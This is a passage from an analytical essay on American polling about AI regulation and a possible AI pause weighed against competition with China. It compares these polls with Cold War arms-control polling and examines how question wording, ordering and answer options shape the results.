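Polls about a real treaty suggest that many people who expect cheating will still back an agreement. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles of that range. Just afterwards, the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* interviewed 1,826 adults, of whom 72% wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty and 11% were against. Yet those who thought the United States could verify Soviet compliance outnumbered those who thought it couldn't by only five points, and 35% believed the treaty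 left America's European allies less protected. Respondents favoured more extensive on-site inspections by three to one. Distrust seems to have led them to want better inspection, and only a few to reject the treaty.

Conditions in 1987 were unusually good for an agreement. A president known for his hostility to the Soviet Union had negotiated the INF Treaty, three-quarters of the public trusted him to know the details, and 57% no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", a phrase that 55% had accepted three years earlier. Conditions were less favorable in 2019, when the Trump administration was withdrawing from the treaty because, it said, Russia had been cheating. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2019) gave 1,131 registered voters the administration's argument, which included the sentence "We cannot let Russia cheat without consequences" and the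 claim that the treaty constrained the United States in Asia while China built the banned missiles freely. Voice of the People's *Two-Thirds Oppose US Withdrawal From Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty, New Survey Finds* reports that 65% found the argument convincing but 66% wanted to stay in the treaty, so at least 31% did both. Among Republicans, 80% found the argument convincing, and 55% still opposed leaving.

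The Maryland researchers had also given voters an argument for staying, which 68% found convincing. The option to stay included redoubled efforts to settle both sides' complaints, which made it more attractive than simply tolerating Russian violations. Even so, the survey is strong evidence that a believable accusation of cheating is not enough to end support for mutual restraint.

The INF evidence is weaker for proposed agreements than for existing treaties. By 2019 the INF Treaty had been in force for three decades, so leaving it was the drastic step. The nuclear freeze never took effect, and neither has any US–China agreement to limit AI. In both cases, opponents could describe the risks of an unwritten agreement, and supporters had no inspection record to cite in reply.

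## The view that support for AI restraint survives the China argument

Supporters of AI regulation, and some pollsters, say that regulation, unlike the nuclear freeze, keeps its majority support when a question mentions what a rival might gain. They accept that the China argument worries people but claim that most Americans still choose regulation when they have to pick.

### Polls that attach a price to rules

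In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. One was strict regulation to keep AI safe and fair, even if innovation slowed and American companies became "less competitive globally". The other was fewer rules so that the country could innovate quickly and compete, even if the risks from AI increased. According to the firm's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% chose strict rules, 20% chose fewer and 18% were unsure. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, but majorities of Republicans and independents did too.

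This question didn't mention China, but Change Research's (2025) questionnaire shows that the question just before it did. It told respondents that the government had policies to slow China's AI development and asked whether to continue them, so most people were probably thinking of China when they weighed competitiveness against safety. On the China question, 65% thought that preserving the American lead was a worthwhile goal. This figure seems to include both people who wanted to continue the policies and people who liked the aim but thought the policies weren't working. Since 62% chose strict rules and 65% endorsed the lead, at least 27% of voters must have wanted both. Among Republicans the overlap was at least 30%, because 80% endorsed the lead and more than half chose strict rules.

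In 1982, Americans wanted both to stop the arms race and to stay level with the Soviet Union, but most cared more about staying level. In 2025, they ranked AI safety above competitiveness by three to one.

A year later, Change Research tested a harsher trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, in which stricter rules might mean ceding the American lead in AI to China. A majority still chose the rules, but the summary gives no percentage, so the majority could be narrow or as large as the year before. Swartz also describes Republican opinion more cautiously than in 2025, saying only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which may mean a plurality.

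Neither survey included a version of the question that left out the drawback of restraint, so they can't show how much mentioning it reduced support. In 2025 Change Research recruited people through Facebook advertisements and text messages, and weighting may not fully correct for who responds to those. The AI questions came near the end of a long questionnaire, after dozens of items about Donald Trump's conduct in office, which may have made some respondents less favorable to any position they associated with him.

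Gallup found a larger majority when it asked about a milder trade-off. In its 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that the 80% included 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views. But the question about rules mentioned only slower development, and respondents could easily believe that the United States would stay ahead at a slower pace. The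 word "maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, and Gallup did not say which rules it meant.

Two other polls named the rival in the question. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes interviews with 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for Napolitan News Service (2026) and asked which of two courses was the bigger risk.

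| Poll | What respondents heard about the price of caution | Chose caution or rules | Chose speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | AI would develop more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | No stated price, but rapid development would keep the US ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation and less competitive American companies | 62% | 20% |
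| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict regulation might allow countries like China to lead the world in AI | 43% | 33% |

Support for caution is lowest where the pollster said most plainly what China might gain. That pattern fits the sceptics' view, although the polls differ in too many ways for the table to prove it. Rasmussen asked about risks rather than policies, and 23% of his respondents weren't sure, but only a third of all respondents accepted the China argument. Republicans weren't especially responsive to it either. Napolitan News Service reports that 48% of them thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats.

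In a May 2026 poll, 54% of Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement put safe and well-regulated AI first "even if that means China develops faster", according to the news report *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Trump's MAGA voters, who should be the most receptive to the China argument, split evenly, 42% to 42%.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked respondents the same question in one survey before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but half of respondents still preferred limits on AI development. Asking the same people twice probably exaggerated the shift, though it is still too large to dismiss.

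People can also accept an argument against regulation and support regulation anyway. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation, which ran the 2019 survey on the INF Treaty, gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against AI regulation. According to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments that rules could stifle innovation or that private companies could deal with risks faster than government. Between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Afterwards, 79% backed government certification of AI systems and 78% backed government audits of systems already in use. At least 38% therefore accepted an argument against regulation and still wanted certification.

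### The rival as a reason for caution

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans on the race argument in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

The institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent who feared China had a good reason to choose it. But in the nuclear freeze debate, fear of the Soviet Union was mostly an argument against restraint.

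Another question in that poll was about how the country should use its lead. Half of voters wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. This is strong evidence against the idea that voters want to win the race no matter what, but the institute had told them that the United States was ahead and could impose limits on others, so they did not have to choose between safety and the lead.

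### Why AI rules might hold up better than the freeze

Many of the harms that Americans expect from AI would happen at home. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who pictures "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate he works. A law that slowed those trucks' arrival would protect his job whatever China did. The nuclear freeze was different because it addressed the danger from Soviet weapons, and an American halt alone would have removed none of them.

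Some people also reject the race argument in principle. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the same reporters that she didn't understand why American policy had to follow the logic of "they're doing it, so we have to do it". The polls don't show how many people share her view, but anyone who does would keep supporting the rules even if they were convinced that China would gain.

AI rules are also less risky than disarmament. A company that has to test a system before release can still release it, and a country that falls behind in commercial AI can hope to catch up. The drawbacks described in the 2025 polls were modest. Change Research mentioned less competitive companies, and Gallup mentioned slower development. People can accept such drawbacks without much fear, and some respondents probably doubted they would occur. If this is the main reason support holds up, support should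 weaken when the drawbacks are more serious, for instance if a pollster described a Chinese military advantage.

Many people also distrust the companies that made the race argument. CBS News found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and that more saw a role for government in restricting AI than in promoting it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters, published by Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes industry efforts to block state AI laws. In that poll, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", and large majorities, including 74% of Republicans, thought that big technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. In 1982, by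 contrast, the warnings of Soviet superiority came from a president and a defense secretary who had access to secret intelligence and were not selling a product.

Distrust of the messenger has become harder to use as an explanation. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown, and the best-known person making the China argument was Trump. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, so he may not persuade many people outside his party either. But none of the trade-off questions identified who was making the argument, so distrust can't easily explain why respondents chose strict rules when a pollster stated the trade-off as fact, though it could explain why advertisements fail.

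### Who paid for the polls

Several of the polls showing support for regulation come from organisations that want it. Besides the AI Policy Institute, they include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative organisations with members, including actors, musicians and writers, whose work AI could replace. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people in the campaign's survey supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign called this "a vote-moving issue". But like AP-NORC's ratings of priorities, the ranking doesn't show which aim people would give up for the other.

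Sponsors can influence results without falsifying anything, since they decide what to ask and how to describe it. Two surveys from May 2026 illustrate this. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, 51% said yes and 49% preferred acting independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, had Morning Consult ask 750 Republican voters whether they would support "President Trump negotiating this kind of agreement with China". In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 77% said yes. Both results can be accurate, since Republicans may well dislike international coordination in general and like a deal that Trump negotiates, but a sponsor who wanted to show Republican support for cooperation could choose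 the second question.

Sponsors also choose which polls to publish. An advocacy group would have little reason to release a poll in which voters sided with the race argument, so published polls probably overstate how often voters choose rules. Counting polls can also mislead because the same pollster's work appears in several places. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that voters want regulation and cites the AI Policy Institute's surveys of August 2023 and January 2024 among its evidence. A reader who sees the institute's work in a memo, a magazine and a newsletter may mistake it for three independent findings.

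Sponsors with less reason to favor restraint have not found that the public opposes it. The technology industry group TechNet commissioned a Morning Consult poll of more than 1,000 registered voters in June 2025. RCR Wireless reports that most were concerned about China outpacing the United States and preferred a national regulatory framework to a state-dominated one. That supports the industry's position on who should regulate, but it doesn't show that voters want no rules. Gingrich's project warned people about China and still found more support for limits than for speed. The 80% figure comes from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to promote American competitiveness.

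Polls from organisations with no campaign on the issue also find support for restraint. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53% said too little. Change Research appears to have had no client for its 2025 AI questions, since the only section it labelled as a client's was about Wikipedia. Advocates' wording has probably made some majorities larger, but it can't account for all of them.

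### A pause is a bigger demand than stricter rules

The more serious objection is that these polls ask about mild measures. "Strict rules" could mean a ban on dangerous systems, but it could also mean safety tests or warning labels. A pause in developing advanced AI is much closer to the nuclear freeze. Comparing the 62% who would accept strict rules even with some loss of competitiveness to the 30% who would accept a freeze under a Soviet advantage may make support for AI restraint look stronger than it is, because the AI question involved a milder measure and a smaller sacrifice.

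A majority supports a pause when the question doesn't mention a rival country. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described "expert-level" AI as matching skilled human experts across many tasks and "superhuman" AI as far exceeding them. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

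However, respondents in that survey could support a pause along with other approaches, because they rated each one separately. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists regulating AI like software among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. If at least 64% supported each, at least 28% supported both, even though software companies don't have to stop work until they prove their products safe. Many respondents probably supported caution in general.

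The survey asked about international competition as a reason to develop expert-level AI, not as a drawback of the pause. Competing with other countries ranked sixth of seven reasons, with 60% calling it a good one. At least 24% of adults therefore supported the pause and also thought competition was a good reason to keep developing. Bryson Gillette did not ask them to choose between the two. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to value competition (66%, compared with 58% of those who knew least) and to oppose developing expert-level AI under current conditions (71%, compared with 45%). This counts against the idea that people support restraint only because they haven't heard much about AI.

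Support for an outright ban depends heavily on the alternative. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI systems and having no regulation at all, and 48% chose the ban while 18% chose no regulation. When the institute offered safety requirements with government approval before release, 73% supported them, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also found that most voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or leaving companies unrestricted. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME in 2024 that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option".

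None of these polls included a question about whether Americans would support a pause while China continued developing AI. The closest question, from May 2026, mentioned China developing faster, but it concerned safety and regulation, and the reported answers come from Trump voters. Support for a pause is also lower than support for rules. Gallup's 80% for rules would still be a majority after losing 29 points, but the 64% who favoured a pause would fall below half after losing 15. In the Gingrich project's survey, a warning about China moved 14 points of support to the side favouring speed.

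The reasons support for AI rules holds up also apply less well to a pause. An American law on self-driving trucks protects American drivers even if China ignores it. A pause on superhuman AI is meant to prevent dangers such as human extinction, which 66% of Bryson Gillette's respondents called a good reason not to build it. If Chinese developers built such a system anyway, Americans would face much the same danger and would also have lost the lead. Supporters of a pause could still argue that an American halt would buy time or make an agreement easier to reach. But as with the freeze, much of the benefit would depend on the rival stopping too.

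## How the form of the question changes the answer

Two national polls in September 2026, less than a week apart, left different impressions of how much Americans care about competing with China. CBS News reported that most adults thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half rated competing with China as an extremely or very important aim for the government. The results may be closer than they sound, because CBS News' article gives no percentages and "most" can mean 52%. The pollsters also asked in different ways, so the same people could have produced both results.

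### Rating one goal or a list of goals

CBS News asked about the race with China as a goal in its own right, and the same respondents wanted AI development to slow down. The two wishes can both hold because "faster than China" describes a relative speed and "slow down" an absolute one. Suppose American systems improve by 10 points a year on some scale and Chinese systems by 7. An American who wants to cut the pace to 8 still wants to be faster than China. The wishes conflict only if the American pace would fall to 7 or lower. If China cut its own pace to 5, the United States could slow to 6 and still be faster. The CBS News answers therefore fit both a person who would accept only light rules at home and one who would like both countries to slow down a great deal.

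AP-NORC had respondents rate a list of aims one by one, and its published figures count only those who called an aim extremely or very important. This leaves out anyone who thought competing with China was moderately important, though the same person could easily have told CBS News that the United States must be faster. Competition may also have looked less pressing next to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers than it would have alone. Even so, at least a quarter of adults must have given high ratings to both human control and competing with China.

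Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but Republicans were more likely to put a high value on competing with countries like China. The list shows this difference between aims, which a single question would miss. If people took "competing with China" to mean "promoting innovation", the parties should have split on both aims or on neither. Naming China probably makes people think of military power, or of Trump's case against a slowdown.

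The gap between the parties also varies across polls on the pace of AI. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only five points (71% to 66%) on a similar question. Wording may explain part of the difference. But Trump had publicly resisted a slowdown by the time AP-NORC published its results, and some Republicans may have followed him.

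### What sits on the other side of a forced choice

Fox News has asked registered voters to choose between caution and speed on AI at least twice, and about 80% chose caution and 20% chose speed both times. In the December 2025 poll, the fast option was rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on the May 2026 poll, in which voters chose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and neither option mentioned a rival. Other differences between the polls could have hidden an effect, but if naming China strongly increased support for speed, the fast option would probably have done better in December.

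The two majorities differed by age, though. In December, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution than voters 65 and over. In May, 88% of the older group put the public first, compared with 66% of the younger group. Perhaps older voters care little about innovation and a good deal about China. The age groups are small, and Fox News' December article doesn't give the size of the age gap, so the reversal could be partly chance. Even so, the identical totals don't necessarily reflect the same opinion.

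A clearer example comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, whose questions and results appear in *AI Toplines* (2026). When asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping AI away from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Yet when told that some leaders wanted American companies to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", only 19% wanted the government to concentrate on helping companies develop AI quickly, while 69% wanted it to concentrate on safety review.

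At least 40% of voters must have chosen both the strategic advantage and the safety review. These voters may not agree with advocates of the race argument that the advantage depends on speed. The question about goals tied the advantage to keeping technology out of enemy hands, and a person can want that along with slow, closely inspected development at home. Because the institute put the advantage and keeping technology from enemies into a single option, the 71% doesn't show which of the two people cared about.

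### The AI Policy Institute's eight wordings

The AI Policy Institute argues in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters support government oversight of AI however pollsters word the question. Its survey tried eight wordings, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| What voters chose or judged | Case against oversight that voters heard | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
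| Mandatory safety measures, or no regulation | None, but users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts under no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Some leaders want companies to innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
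| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much control by officials | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |
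| Government tests for national-security risks | Too much government influence, slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |

None of the eight wordings mentions China, so the range from 59% to 78% does not test the race argument. It is evidence that support survives complaints about red tape, slower innovation and government power. The mention of foreign competitors comes closest to the race argument, but a voter could take those to be European or Japanese companies, and the institute did not say that safety review would let them catch up. It also added the reply that some officials now feared serious national security risks from unreviewed models. In the question about required tests, supporters of the bill said it would "stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology", so that question mentioned adversaries only as a reason for restraint.

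The institute says its forced choices set each option against its "strongest objection". But one argument its own report attributes to sceptics of regulation, that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China", appears in none of the eight wordings.

The range is also a poor measure of the effect of wording, because the eight questions describe different policies. People may simply prefer voluntary testing by a government office to a legal requirement to pass a review, or the reverse. The institute says it used split samples for some of its framings. Its toplines list a reduced count for questions that only some people answered, but they list none for these eight. If every voter answered all eight, some may have repeated earlier answers to be consistent.

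The lowest figure, 59%, may reflect opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI. The institute described the national-security tests as something the federal government was already working on with AI companies. The tests had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, the reverse of the usual pattern for regulation, and 94% of the Democrats in the survey disapproved of Trump's performance as president.

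China does appear in an objection elsewhere in the survey, in a question about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The institute told voters that, according to opponents, agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The proposal got 55% support and 26% opposition, with 19% unsure. It had the lowest support and the highest opposition of all the proposals that voters were asked to support or oppose.

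A sceptic of AI restraint would predict that result, but there are other explanations. The objection also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, and many Republicans dislike international coordination in any case, as Fox News found in May. Support for the proposal was also only four points lower than support for the national-security tests. At most, the result shows that 55% of likely voters backed an international measure even when the question attributed the China objection to unnamed opponents.

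### Changing the alternative

The institute's questions on data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need, come closer to a controlled test of wording. Voters first chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative to the identically worded ban was data centres whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails.

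Support for a ban can fall in this way without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes regulated data centres best, no data centres second and unregulated ones least would choose a ban over unregulated data centres but not over regulated ones. At least 19% of voters must have preferred a ban to unregulated data centres without preferring it to regulated ones. The drop was nearly the same in each party, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans, which suggests that voters were responding to the options rather than to party cues. The guardrails included job protections and transparency rules as well as safety requirements, so regulation with fewer protections might have drawn fewer people away from the ban.

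A poll that asks only whether people support or oppose new data centres does not show how many opponents would accept one with rules. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, in which 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community and 66% opposed building more in the United States. A politician could read the 72% as a demand for a ban, but if the institute's voters are any guide, many of those opponents would accept a data centre with rules.

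The change was even larger for AI systems themselves. The institute described a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved that they would be safe. This is very close to what campaigners mean by a pause. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against regulatory guardrails. Support for nearly the same ban fell by 42 points without any mention of a rival. Support for the nuclear freeze fell as far in 1982, when pollsters described a Soviet advantage.

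The two drops have different causes. In 1982 respondents were judging a worse version of the freeze, while in 2026 the ban was unchanged but the alternative to it had improved. Still, the comparison should make people wary of treating a collapse in support as evidence of how strongly the adversary affects opinion. The same caution applies to polling on whether Americans would pause AI development while China continued. If pollsters ask them to choose between a pause and continued development under strict rules, the pause will probably lose badly whether or not the question mentions China, and people could wrongly attribute the result to the mention of China.

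### One measure in five versions

A support/oppose question avoids the problem of changing alternatives because the measure stays fixed and only what respondents are told about China varies. For example, a pollster could describe a law barring American companies from building AI systems more powerful than today's until independent tests show they are safe. The pollster could stop there or add one of four sentences about China.

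| Version | Sentence added | What the share in favour measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Approval of the pause, given whatever people already assume about China |
| Possible loss | "The United States might fall behind China in AI." | Willingness to run the risk, at odds that people judge for themselves |
| Certain loss | "The United States will fall behind China in AI." | Willingness to accept the loss, including among people who don't expect it |
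| China accepts | "China has accepted the same rule for its own companies." | Support for mutual restraint, with people left to judge whether China will comply |
| China cheats | "China has accepted the same rule but will secretly break it." | Willingness to keep a promise that the rival is breaking |

The share of people who support a policy can differ widely between versions of a question even if nobody's values change. The following table shows how many of 100 hypothetical people, grouped by what they want, would support each version.

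| Number of people and what they want | Plain | Possible loss | Certain loss | China accepts | China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 want the pause whatever China does | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 15 would risk falling behind, but not accept it as certain | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 feel the same about falling behind, but think that a cheating China would still slow down | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
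| 12 want a pause only if it binds China, but don't think of China unless someone mentions it | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 want a pause only if it binds China, and think of China unprompted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 oppose any pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total in favour** | **67** | **55** | **35** | **75** | **40** |

A campaigner for an agreement with China could truthfully say that 75% of these people want a pause, and an opponent that 35% do. The opponent could also say that support nearly halves, from 67% to 35%, once people learn the consequences. This 32-point drop combines two groups. Twelve people hadn't thought about China and withdrew their support as soon as the pollster mentioned it, which fits the view that support for restraint is shallow. The other twenty had supported a pause conditionally from the start, allowing for some risk of falling behind, and withdrew their support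 only when the pollster said falling behind was certain. A poll that asked only the plain question and the certain-loss question could not separate these groups.

Most of the AI polls that mention a loss of American leadership, including Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) and the one that Swartz describes, resemble the possible-loss version. They provide little evidence of how people would react if they were sure the United States would lose its lead.

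The version in which China cheats is flawed because it tells respondents that China will secretly break the agreement, which no government would know in advance. Some respondents might want to sign, inspect, and withdraw if inspectors found a violation, but the question doesn't offer that option. It would be more realistic to tell them that China might cheat and that inspectors might miss it. Answers would then depend partly on trust in the inspectors, as they did in polls about the Soviet Union.

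Distrust would probably also make the result of a real poll lower than the example's 75% for the version in which China accepts the rule, because that figure is based on everyone believing China's promise.

None of the five versions isolates the effect of naming China. To measure that, the pollster would need another possible-loss version that says "other countries" instead of "China". Each added version leaves fewer people per version, and splitting a survey of 2,000 people five ways already leaves only 400 in each. With simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 6.9 points. The 12-point drop from the plain version to the possible-loss version would probably show up, but the effect of the name alone could easily be too small to detect.

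### Question order, agreement and "not sure"

Earlier questions in a poll can change the answers to a later one, even when its wording stays the same. In the best-known example, from 1948, the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. Just over a third of Americans said yes when this question came first, but nearly three-quarters did when it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. People who had just supported access for American reporters found it hard to refuse it to Communist ones.

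A similar sense of fairness could affect polls about a pause. If a pollster first asks whether China should stop building more powerful AI, many Americans will say yes, and some will then feel that their own country should do the same. Asking about the United States first would remove that effect. Earlier questions can also remind people of a danger. If the AI Policy Institute asked its questions in the order its toplines list them, voters had answered 18 about AI before the one on international standards. Several of the 18 described cyberattacks and bioweapons, which could raise support for standards. Three of the later ones concerned adversaries or foreign governments, which could make the objection about China more persuasive. Only a survey that randomised the order could separate these influences.

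The order of the answers also matters, since some people choose whichever they see first. In its June 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI and rotated which country came first, so that neither would benefit overall from being listed first.

Agree/disagree questions have a separate weakness, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Some people agree with a statement because agreeing is polite or takes less effort than thinking of a reply. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave half their respondents the statement that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other half the reverse. Nearly 60% of each half agreed, so at least some respondents would have agreed with either version.

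Both sides of the AI debate use this format. In November 2025, a pollster working for TechNet (2025), the technology industry group, asked people whether they agreed that making it easy for startups and small businesses to innovate was important to help the United States "avoid being overtaken by China". About 62% agreed, 15% disagreed and 22% had no opinion. Disagreeing was awkward because it could mean either that small firms don't matter or that a Chinese lead doesn't. The pollster also reminded respondents that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, which may have made regulation look excessive. A neighbouring statement that favoured a single national standard and didn't mention China got slightly more agreement, at 69%.

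The AI Policy Institute's agree/disagree questions found even higher support. In its June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over them. The temporary ban on more powerful systems rests on much the same reasoning, yet only 21% preferred it to guardrails. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with the statement and chosen guardrails over the ban. Some of them may have seen a real difference, because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, while the statement covered only those smarter than humans. But agreement with a statement is weak evidence of what people would choose if they were offered an alternative.

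The last problem is that some polls don't let people say they don't know. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI would do to the number of jobs, 18% said it would increase them, 65% said it would decrease them and 17% expected no effect. Those answers add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as undecided. When the Pew Research Center asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 25% chose "not sure". On a subject as unfamiliar as AI competition with China, a poll without that option may record many guesses as opinions.

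Some comparisons between polls are unfair because not every poll offers a "not sure" option. In Rasmussen's March survey, almost a quarter of voters weren't sure whether limited regulation or strict rules were riskier. Among those who picked a side, 57% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk. That is the fairer figure to compare with Fox News' 80%, since nearly everyone in the Fox News poll chose one of its two answers. Leaving out unsure respondents also raises support for rules from 62% to 76% in Change Research's 2025 trade-off question and from 80% to 90% in Gallup's. Support for caution is still lowest in Rasmussen's poll, which said that China might lead the world, so the missing "not sure" options don't account for that pattern.

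Adding reasons to a question also reduces the number of people who have no opinion. *Experimental Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses* (Kinder and Nelson, 1990) analysed a national survey that randomly varied whether people heard reasons for two positions on Russia. Everyone heard that some Americans wanted to cooperate more with Russia and others wanted to be tougher. Half also heard that cooperation would reduce the chances of nuclear war, and that Russian leaders were communists who still wanted to take over the world. Significantly fewer people in that half said "don't know". The same happened with a question about government help for Black Americans, but not with one about abortion, on which almost everybody already had an opinion.

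Kinder and Nelson thought the extra answers were probably real opinions, though they admitted they couldn't rule out answers made up on the spot. They also argued that questions should include the arguments politicians are using, because people use those arguments to form their opinions. By that reasoning, a plain question about an AI pause isn't neutral, because it leaves out the objection voters are most likely to hear from Trump. But someone has to choose which arguments to include, and a pollster can present several objections and still miss an important one, as the AI Policy Institute's eight wordings show.

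A sentence about China can increase opposition to a pause without reducing support if it mainly helps undecided people decide. Suppose 60% support a pause, 20% oppose it and 20% aren't sure, and after hearing about China 60% support it, 32% oppose it and 8% aren't sure. The lead has shrunk from 40 points to 28, but perhaps no one has stopped supporting the pause. Reporting only the lead would make this look like a loss of support, so experiments on the China argument need to report all three shares.

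## What happens when adversary messages are randomly assigned

Only a randomised experiment can show whether wording about an adversary itself changes people's answers, and very few researchers have run one with arguments about a rival state. The experiment closest to the AI debate dates from 2018, and the others are about nuclear disarmament and autonomous weapons.

### Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment

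Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment on 2,000 American adults in June 2018, before the release of ChatGPT. They registered their analysis plan beforehand, which discourages researchers from trying different analyses until one gives a striking result. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter, the control group, read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages.

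Respondents given the stay-ahead message read that some leaders in the military and the technology industry wanted the government to invest much more in AI research and to work with American companies on military systems, so that the country stayed ahead of China. They also read a quotation from a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project and warned that China was "on a path to getting there first".

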